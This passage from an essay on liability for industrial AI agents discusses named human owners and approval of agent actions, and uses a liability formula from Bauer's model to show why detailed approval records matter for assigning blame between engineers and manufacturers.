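The usual reply is that if no one is named, nobody is responsible, which is worse. Kuntz (2026), in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?*, argues that technology can't be held responsible, so the business must be. Kuntz wants every AI agent to have a named owner, every action to be traceable, and a person to approve actions that affect operations or safety, and says generative AI should not control equipment or alter safety settings at all. As an executive at Augmentir, which sells AI agents to factories, Kuntz has an interest in placing responsibility on the customer. But Kuntz also traces liability to the system's design and data, which the vendor at least partly controls.

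This reply is convincing if the named person can actually reject a tool. A process engineer with that power will ask for better data and turn down a bad tool that an anonymous committee may approve, because she knows she will have to explain the result. The engineer's records also help an injured worker show what went wrong, and they protect her if she objected and somebody overruled her.

Bauer's model gives a reason to value the records in money. Suppose a factory hires an outside firm to check its AI-written code, and the firm promises to pay a sum *L* if its checking fails. If a failure would cost the factory *v* and the factory could prove it with probability *θ*, the promise covers the loss on average only if

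*L* ≥ *v* / *θ*

For a loss of €1 million and a 50% chance of proof, *L* must be at least €2 million. A court may refuse to enforce that sum because it is twice the actual loss and looks like a penalty. If good records raise the chance of proof to 80%, *L* only needs to be €1.25 million. In the model, proof becomes harder when the checker relies on the same underlying AI as the tool, since both may make the same mistake. Bauer had professional services in mind, not factory accidents, but the calculation shows why a promise of human review is worth little if nobody can later establish whether it took place.

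Whether a named engineer made the decision or is only taking the blame for other people's decisions depends on what she could do at the time. One engineer might have an hour, the pump's drawings and a test rig, and be allowed to reject the code without asking anyone. If she approves it after the rig shows the pump running dry, she deserves a good part of the blame. Another might have 60 blocks of code to approve before the evening shift, no drawings, and a manager who has twice refused her more time. If she misses the same fault, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever arranged the work that way.

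An ordinary approval log would show only a name, a time and the word "approved" for both engineers. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs to know how many items were waiting, how long the engineer had for each, what the screen showed her, whether she had the right to refuse, and what happened to people who refused. The manufacturer has most of this information and should keep it with the approval. It may be reluctant to, because the record that clears the second engineer is also evidence against it as her employer.
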